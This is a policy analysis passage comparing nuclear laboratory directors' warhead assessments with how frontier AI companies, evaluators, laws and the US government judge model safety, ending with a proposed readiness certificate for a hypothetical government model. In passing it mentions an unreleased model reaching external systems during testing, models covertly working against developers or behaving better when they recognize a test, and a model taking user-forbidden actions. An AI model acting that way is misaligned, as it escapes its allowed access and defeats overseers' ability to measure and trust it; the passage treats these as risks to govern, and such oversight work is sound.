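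NNSA's best argument is that replacing the pits would take decades. Spaulding and Asplund put the age of current pits at roughly 37 to 48 years, so the oldest will be 80 in about 2058. If the factories made 80 pits a year from 2035, they would have produced only about 1,840 by then. That is a good reason to start early if some pits may fail at 80, but a weak reason to cut corners now if nearly all will last more than 100 years, since updated estimates are due within about four years. A study of aging also cannot determine whether the country should build new warheads, which would need new pits however well the old ones last.

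JASON had no warhead program of its own to defend when it checked the laboratories' reasoning and, in 2019, criticized their priorities. But it depended on the laboratories for its data and on NNSA for its contract. The law requiring that a director's letter reach the President unchanged does not cover JASON studies, and NNSA decides how much of each study the public sees. Because the full 2026 report is still withheld, outsiders cannot tell which weapons have the smallest margins for plutonium aging, or how closely JASON's view of those weapons matches what the directors have told the President.

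## Who signs for the safety of frontier AI systems today

No AI company executive is known to sign anything quite like a laboratory director's letter. Senior managers decide whether their company will keep training a powerful model, use it internally or sell it. Each company has its own procedure for these decisions and revises it often.

### Decisions inside the companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to naming the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger safeguards as models acquire more dangerous abilities. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, decided whether the safeguards were adequate and whether Anthropic could deploy a model. They shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate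 body that elects some of the board's members. Amodei and Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, so they have a much larger personal stake in a favorable decision than a weapons laboratory director has in a favorable assessment of a warhead.

Since early 2026 Anthropic has set out its safety argument in periodic Risk Reports, each covering the models it had by a certain date. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the 186-page August report revealed some rather alarming things that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

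OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, divides the work among more people. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then makes a decision, which the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Recording those conditions would help a later reader know when to reopen the question. But OpenAI assigns legal responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, and names no individual.

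OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first keep the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Employees may then use it under close monitoring before customers get access. OpenAI requires a review before each move.

OpenAI has also proposed a check during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star".

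According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In August the company then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and said it was rewriting its safety rules, so the 2025 division of labor may not last. Pausing was probably the right decision, but OpenAI itself decided both whether to pause and when to resume.

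Google DeepMind is the least specific about who decides. Under its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, it prepares a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level", meaning an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards. A corporate governance body then judges whether the case is adequate. An earlier version listed the company's AGI Safety Council as one example of such a body. A council can draw on more expertise than one executive has, but outsiders cannot tell whether any member objected.

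### Two Risk Reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the danger that AI could automate research and development. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a no.

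METR was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. An executive who signed that report would have been right, but partly by luck. A reader who saw only the verdict would not have known that luck was involved.

The August report raised a different problem. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just below two times. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up of more than two times was plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

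A gap of 0.03 means little when the uncertainty is this large. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the doubt readers most needed to know about.

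METR also independently assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, but the public has to trust METR on much of the reasoning.

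### Assessors on company premises

METR got this access after Amodei promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators could work inside Anthropic much as employees do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators, who then publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

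Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in those categories, so the limit depends on the company's restraint.

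In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Transluce will evaluate OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI can ask for redactions and publication delays.

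Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text models produce while reasoning before they answer. They take no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each staff member. The staff may ask for more access, and will publish their requests and OpenAI's refusals.

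Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since those are often the newest models and the public has no other way to learn about them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, but the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and has no government members, so the full report stays within OpenAI's structure.

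Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work an essential part of the deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main restrictions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

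The attestation rule protects OpenAI from rumor, because engineers sometimes misremember or exaggerate. But an engineer who tells Apollo about a problem cannot count on the public hearing of it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to attest, which would make a careful reader suspicious.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the access comparable to an employee's that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Transluce itself warns that it does not have such access. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them.

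Some critics doubt that better access would be enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR had itself disclosed the ties and that it shares a research center with some AI company employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

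The point about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The record on independence is more encouraging. Seven weeks after Gyges wrote, METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account of its own warning threshold, which a captive reviewer probably wouldn't have done. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluator Apollo Research, raises the further concern that companies may give the findings little weight when they decide what to build. None of the published terms requires a company to stop because an assessor objects.

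Earlier in the year, METR tried assessing several companies together. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company supplied its most capable internal models and received a private report. The companies then approved what nonpublic information METR could include in the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone was about to release a model. That schedule suits risks from internal use better than a review timed to a product launch.

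### Disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. OpenAI's definition of these risks, which follows the act closely, includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

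A company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that described a doubtful estimate too confidently could probably rely on that exemption. California does not require any executive to attest personally that a model is safe.

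New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its approach is similar to California's, and developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. It does not appear to require a personal attestation either.

The European Union comes closer to asking for a judgment. Under the AI Act, a company must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of its most capable general-purpose models. Most leading developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and explain why in a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules. The company as a whole makes this commitment. OpenAI assigns oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary and promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

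### Staff who object

California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists, and they can sue if the company punishes them. New York's general labor law protects workers who report dangers to public health or safety. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

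A dispute at OpenAI shows how much the consequences of sharing information depend on whom an employee tells. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had worked on an investigation into a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

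In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers denied mishandling information and wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that they accused the company of punishing them for warning about AI's dangers. OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* also reported.

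Outsiders can't tell from these statements which side is right. But if the researchers had taken a genuine safety concern to an outside organization, California's act would probably not have protected them, because its list of recipients doesn't include nonprofits. An employee may trust an outside expert more than a state lawyer to understand a technical worry, but of the two, the act protects only reports to the lawyer.

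### The federal pre-release framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. A Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government is licensing models in practice.

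On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. Also in June, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Having seen what happened to Anthropic, its competitors will probably treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

Still, the framework lacks much of what makes a license useful. An applicant for a license normally knows the standard, gets a decision from an identifiable office and can appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework works. The public therefore cannot tell which official decides that a model may go ahead, what that official asks the company to show, or whether anyone at the company signs a statement.

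### Proposals for a government project

Several people have proposed that governments build AGI themselves or take control of the effort. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, with long-term contracts for AI and cloud companies. The commission was concerned with winning a race and did not say who would judge whether the resulting system was ready.

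Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI companies to work with it much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Defense Department. This proposal is the closest of those discussed to a GOCO laboratory, since private staff would probably still know the system best. He wanted a clear chain of command but did not say who in it would certify a model.

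*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes an international body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its internal checks would therefore matter even more than a company's. Like the other two proposals, this one does not give a particular official or laboratory head the job of certifying readiness.

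### Five points of comparison

The law requires each nuclear laboratory director to answer a fixed set of questions in a report that must reach the President and Congress unchanged, and it gives the director some protection from reprisal. The arrangements for AI have some of these features, but none has all of them.

| Arrangement | Named person | Fixed question | Fixed recipient | Unaltered delivery | Protection from reprisal |
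|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sign-off (2025 policy) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company can change it | Board and trust | Not guaranteed outside the company | Company policy and state law |
| OpenAI's sign-off (2025 framework) | Chief executive or a delegate | Company can change it | Board committee | Not guaranteed outside the company | Company policy and state law |
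| Google DeepMind's sign-off | No | Company can change it | Internal governance body | Not guaranteed outside the company | Depends on where staff work |
| Embedded assessors | No, an organization reports | Agreed for each project | The public, and sometimes a board committee | Only to the committee, in Transluce's case | Mostly a matter of contract |
| California law | No | Broadly | The public and a state office | Companies may redact public versions | Yes, for certain safety staff |
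| EU law and code | No | Broadly | AI Office | Company writes the report | Yes, for reporting breaches |
| US pre-release framework | Not public | Not public | Federal government | Not public | None known |

The second column of answers may be the most important. A director cannot drop the question about nuclear testing in a year when the answer would be awkward, but an AI company can revise its own thresholds as its models approach them. Such a revision can be honest, since a threshold written two years ago may describe a danger that turned out differently, but a reader still has to check whether a model passed the old test or a new one.

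Suppose Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer thought a new model was too dangerous to release, and the company released it anyway. The board and the trust would probably hear about the disagreement, and METR might discover it. The officer could go to California's attorney general if the danger were specific and substantial. The AI Office in Brussels would receive the company's justification for the release, which might not mention the objection. Federal officials might have tested the model, but no published rule would require them to ask for the officer's opinion, or require anyone to send it to them in the officer's own words.

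## What an AGI readiness certification could borrow

Congress could require an AI company's safety officer to send federal officials any objection in the officer's own words, much as it requires a laboratory director to report on a warhead. Nobody appears to have proposed copying the directors' assessment for AI, although several authors have drawn other lessons from nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how states check that others are keeping their agreements. It looks at the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of treaty, finds no known major failures, and is cautiously optimistic about verifying agreements on AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, which were developed with state involvement, with AI, which private companies are developing with little oversight.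 *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI that companies use internally, cites Air Force rules against tampering with nuclear weapons.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal that more closely resembles the laboratories' arrangement. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors for frontier AI. The three weapons laboratories are also centers of this kind, but their directors report on weapons that their own staff look after, whereas the AI assessors would evaluate other organizations' systems.

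A certificate modeled on the directors' letters is therefore a new idea, and the arguments about it below are this report's own analysis.

### A certificate for a state project

Suppose the US government owns an AGI project and a contractor runs it. The project has trained a model called M-4, which the government wants to use in federal agencies. The contractor's technical head, who directed the training, must report whether M-4 is ready. The law might require the following:

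| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Question | For each condition that the government set before testing, the head answers "met", "not met" or "cannot be determined" |
| Evidence | The head describes the tests, how close each result came to the limit, how uncertain it is, and any incident still under investigation |
| What cannot be determined | The head lists dangers that the tests could not measure or the conditions leave out, and anything that made an accurate judgment difficult |
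| Rival team's report | A second team with full access to M-4 writes its own report, and the head attaches it unedited with a reply |
| Recipients | The responsible secretary has seven days to send everything unchanged to the President, who has seven more to send it to Congress |
| Fallback | If Congress has nothing after 21 days, the head and the rival team's leader brief the responsible committees and hand over both reports |
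| Start of use | Agencies may not use M-4 until the committees have the reports |

One condition might be that M-4 takes an action its user has forbidden in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If M-4 took no forbidden actions in about 30,000 trials, the formula used earlier for clean samples of warheads would put the 95 percent upper bound just below that limit, and the head could answer "met". If it took eight in 30,000 trials, the 95 percent lower bound would be about 1.3 in 10,000, which is above the limit, so the head would answer "not met".

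Two forbidden actions would be harder to interpret. The observed rate would be 0.67 in 10,000, which is under the limit, but the upper bound would be 2.1 in 10,000. The honest answer would be "cannot be determined", even though an executive could truthfully announce that M-4 had performed better than the government required.

### The failures each part would prevent

If officials set the conditions before testing, nobody can adjust them afterward to fit the results, as a company can when it writes its own thresholds. The government could still change a condition for M-4, but only openly and before the head had reported.

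Before the *Challenger* launch, Morton Thiokol's managers treated a lack of data as permission to go ahead. A technical head who can only answer yes or no will be tempted to do the same. Allowing the answer "cannot be determined" prevents a lack of evidence from being treated as evidence of safety, provided the law does not count that answer as a pass.

The list of dangers outside the conditions guards against officials overlooking a danger when they set the conditions. If they set nine sensible conditions but miss a tenth danger that the engineers noticed during training, M-4 could meet every condition and still worry the people who built it. A laboratory director has a similar chance to warn of a problem when describing matters that hinder an accurate assessment.

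A director can soften a red team's criticism when summarizing it. Attaching the rival team's full report would prevent that, but reviewers writing for Congress may be more combative than those from a rival weapons laboratory, who report privately to the director. The two teams should therefore discuss a draft in private first, so they can correct simple errors without embarrassment.

The deadlines and the briefing would prevent a secretary or president from withholding bad news. If the laboratory directors' reports do not arrive, the directors can only brief the committees, but M-4's head would also hand over the documents. The ban on using M-4 before the documents arrive matters even more. Warheads are already in service when the directors assess them, so a late letter changes little, but without the ban, agencies could rely on M-4 for months before anyone in Congress read a warning about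 it.

### Where warheads and models differ

The stockpile contains only a few weapon types, and the laboratories can draw on records of past nuclear tests. They also know a good deal about what counts as failure. A primary that releases too little energy will not set off the secondary, whatever rules officials issue.

Officials chose the limit of 1 in 10,000 for M-4. The head could calculate a margin and an uncertainty, as weapons scientists do, but the margin would only measure the distance to that chosen limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) observes that Cold War risk analyses established accepted thresholds for nuclear and other safety-critical systems, while governments have yet to agree on tolerable risks for AI. The head should therefore report how far M-4 is from the limit without calling that distance a safety margin.

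AI testers have a large advantage over weapons laboratories, which could not take apart 30,000 warheads, because they can run a model again and again. But the trials have to resemble real use, and nobody can let the most important failures, such as a model helping someone cause a mass killing, happen as an experiment. Models may also recognize a test and behave better during it than in use. So 30,000 clean trials of M-4 would be weaker evidence than 30,000 clean trials of a switch.

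Timing is also a problem, because the directors' assessment takes more than a year. A yearly letter on AI would often describe a model that its users had already replaced. For example, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain on March 3, 2026, and five weeks later Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, which other parts of the government soon wanted to use. The dates come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's decision.

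According to the same ruling, the versions of Claude that Anthropic supplies for the Pentagon's systems do not change once in place, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one. This makes certification easier, because a certificate could apply to one fixed version of M-4, whereas a warhead ages even if nobody touches it. The certificate should lapse if the project retrains M-4, connects it to new tools or gives it to a different kind of user. It should also lapse after a serious incident, and perhaps after 90 days regardless, because people keep finding new ways to misuse a model that has not changed.

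On a faster schedule, a technical head with three weeks to gather evidence and a smaller staff than a weapons laboratory's would have to answer "cannot be determined" more often. If officials came to see that answer as a formality to get around, the certificate would do little good.

Unlike a warhead in storage, a model can also cause harm while its developers are testing it, as OpenAI learned when an unreleased model reached external systems. A certificate for release would come too late to prevent that. The technical head would need to write a shorter report before employees used M-4 for their own work, and another before any training run likely to give a model dangerous new abilities. The report before training would be more like a forecast than an assessment, because the model would not exist yet.

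### Finding a rival team

Los Alamos and Livermore compete for work and prestige, but one government owns them both and can order each to open its records to the other. OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing products. A reviewer from OpenAI could learn Anthropic's trade secrets or delay a release with weak objections, and Anthropic would suspect these motives even in an honest reviewer. Giving one company a say over its competitor's product would also raise the legal problem that the Supreme Court found in *Carter Coal*.

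A single state project would end this rivalry, but if the government gathered the best researchers into one organization, few people outside it would know enough to check their work. Sandia already has this problem with the nonnuclear parts of weapons. Evaluators such as METR could help, but most of them test models that other people have trained. They could detect M-4's bad behavior in a test more easily than they could trace it to a particular part of its training.

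For M-4, the government would do better to fund a second team at a separate site, with its own computers and methods of training and testing. The team could train smaller models to check the project's claims and repeat the most important tests on M-4 itself, without having to build a second AGI. This would be expensive, and the two teams would tend to become more alike as staff moved between them. A second team is still probably the part of the nuclear arrangement most worth paying for, because the other safeguards only help officials learn what the experts already know.

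### What a contractor may answer

Checking whether M-4 meets its conditions is mainly a technical job, but whether to accept the remaining risk is a political decision. If agencies gave M-4 a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 forbidden actions a day. That might be tolerable if M-4 were sending emails too early, but not if it were deleting medical records. The technical head can estimate how many records M-4 would delete, but has no special authority to decide how many deletions a faster benefits system is worth. A contractor that made that choice for the government would probably be doing work that the procurement rules reserve for federal employees.

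*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* similarly argues that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable calls for democratic deliberation. A critic could reasonably reply that the two questions cannot be kept apart, because someone has to define a "forbidden action" and choose the confidence level. With 30,000 clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound on M-4's failure rate falls just below 1 in 10,000, but the 99 percent bound is about 1.5 in 10,000. An official who required 99 percent confidence instead of 95 would change the finding from "met" to "cannot be determined".

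Someone has to make these choices, so the law should assign them to the government and require it to make them in advance. The contractor's engineers would have to help, because officials may not know which tests are possible. The engineers could propose conditions for an official to approve, reject or change, and the rival team could comment if the conditions looked too easy. The contractor would still have some influence over the political question, but officials could see where it was using that influence.

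The technical head should be free to comment on whether to proceed. Someone who thinks a model could cause a catastrophe should not have to stay silent because it met nine conditions. Laboratory directors must list nuclear tests that "might have value", and M-4's head could similarly be required to say what he or she would do with another month. A head who would spend it investigating odd behavior in long tasks would be giving the President important information without claiming the right to decide.

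### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a company answers both questions and writes its answers into a contract. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

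Anthropic's reasons for keeping the limits were only partly technical. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which is a technical judgment much like "not met". He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which is a largely political judgment, though a reasonable one to raise. Anthropic added that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose.

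On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply-chain risk. He also threatened that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. NNSA was among the agencies that sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

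Hegseth's formal designation relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this to mean covert acts, not a supplier openly insisting on certain terms. The government did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a Claude model once it was in the Pentagon's systems.

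Lin also concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. They had called the company hostile, yet told it on March 4, a day after the designation, that a deal was "very close". They had not explained why milder measures would fail. Emil Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the department's rules assigned the assessment to its intelligence under secretary.

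The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result by two votes to one on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillful control, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

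The evidence for those worries was weaker than it sounds. In the main example of a refusal, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation. Even without proof of bad faith, a military planner may still want a supplier whose product will not refuse an order, but the Pentagon could have met that need by buying from someone else.

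Katsas also rejected the First Amendment claim. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he argued that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. His timeline makes it unlikely that Anthropic's opinions alone caused the break. Lin's account better explains why the government then barred contractors from doing business with Anthropic, an order the government's own lawyers admitted had no basis in the statute. The government probably had both motives.

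Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, calls the precedent troubling for any technology company that sells to the military. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

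On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, since it had reversed three major rulings for the executive branch since 2018. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Even if Anthropic wins, it will have spent many months under a penalty that other companies could see.

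Katsas's distinction between speech and the refusal of a term would help M-4's technical head more than it helped Anthropic. A head who reports that M-4 does not meet the condition for autonomous weapons is not refusing anything, and the government can still decide to use it. The government would also own M-4, so the contractor would have no terms of use to enforce. That would remove the dispute over a corporate "veto", but it would also remove a private check on a reckless government.

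The Constitution might still offer the head little protection. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and a judge might apply the same rule to a report that a contractor's employee has to write. The protection would have to come from a statute like section 6126. That section protects a laboratory director but does not expressly protect the director's company, and in Anthropic's case the Pentagon put pressure on the company. A law for M-4 should forbid officials to cut the contractor's fee, end its contract or exclude it from other federal work because of what the head reported. It should also let the contractor go to court quickly.

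### Who should sign

A federal signatory would have no shares in the contractor and no fee to protect, and Congress could summon the signatory to explain a bad decision. The signatory might not need to have built M-4. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California case, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests, so officials can evidently learn a good deal about how a model behaves without its developer's help.

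But the tests compare a model's responses with baselines and with what people would do, and a model that learned something dangerous in training might pass them. A federal official may also have a conflict of interest as serious as any executive's. Michael was bargaining with Anthropic when he judged the risk it posed. An official whose president had promised to deploy M-4 by the summer would have an obvious reason to find it ready.

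The case for having the contractor's technical head sign the certification is that the head knows which training runs went wrong and which results surprised the staff, and does not work for the officials who want the model. The main difficulty is the head's own ambitions. Laura McGill told Sandia Lab News that the annual certification is Sandia's most important responsibility, but an AGI project would exist mainly to build more capable models, so its head would be judging his or her own success. Congress could reduce the conflict by barring the head from holding shares in AI companies and by not tying the contractor's fee to release dates, but no law could remove the head's pride in the work.

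The head and the responsible secretary should sign different statements. The head would sign the answers on the conditions and the list of what nobody could determine. The secretary, who is appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would sign a statement accepting the remaining risk for a particular use and explaining why. If both signed the same statement, the secretary might assume that the head had checked everything, while the head might assume that the secretary would stop the project if the risk were too high.

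If M-4 took two forbidden actions in 30,000 trials, the head would answer "cannot be determined" and add that, at the same rate, a total of about 270,000 trials would bring the upper bound under the limit. The secretary could order the extra trials or accept the risk and deploy M-4 now. The head, a contractor's employee, could not veto the deployment, so the decision would stay with the government. But if the secretary deployed M-4 now, he or she would have to tell Congress in writing why the agencies could not wait for the other 240,000 trials.
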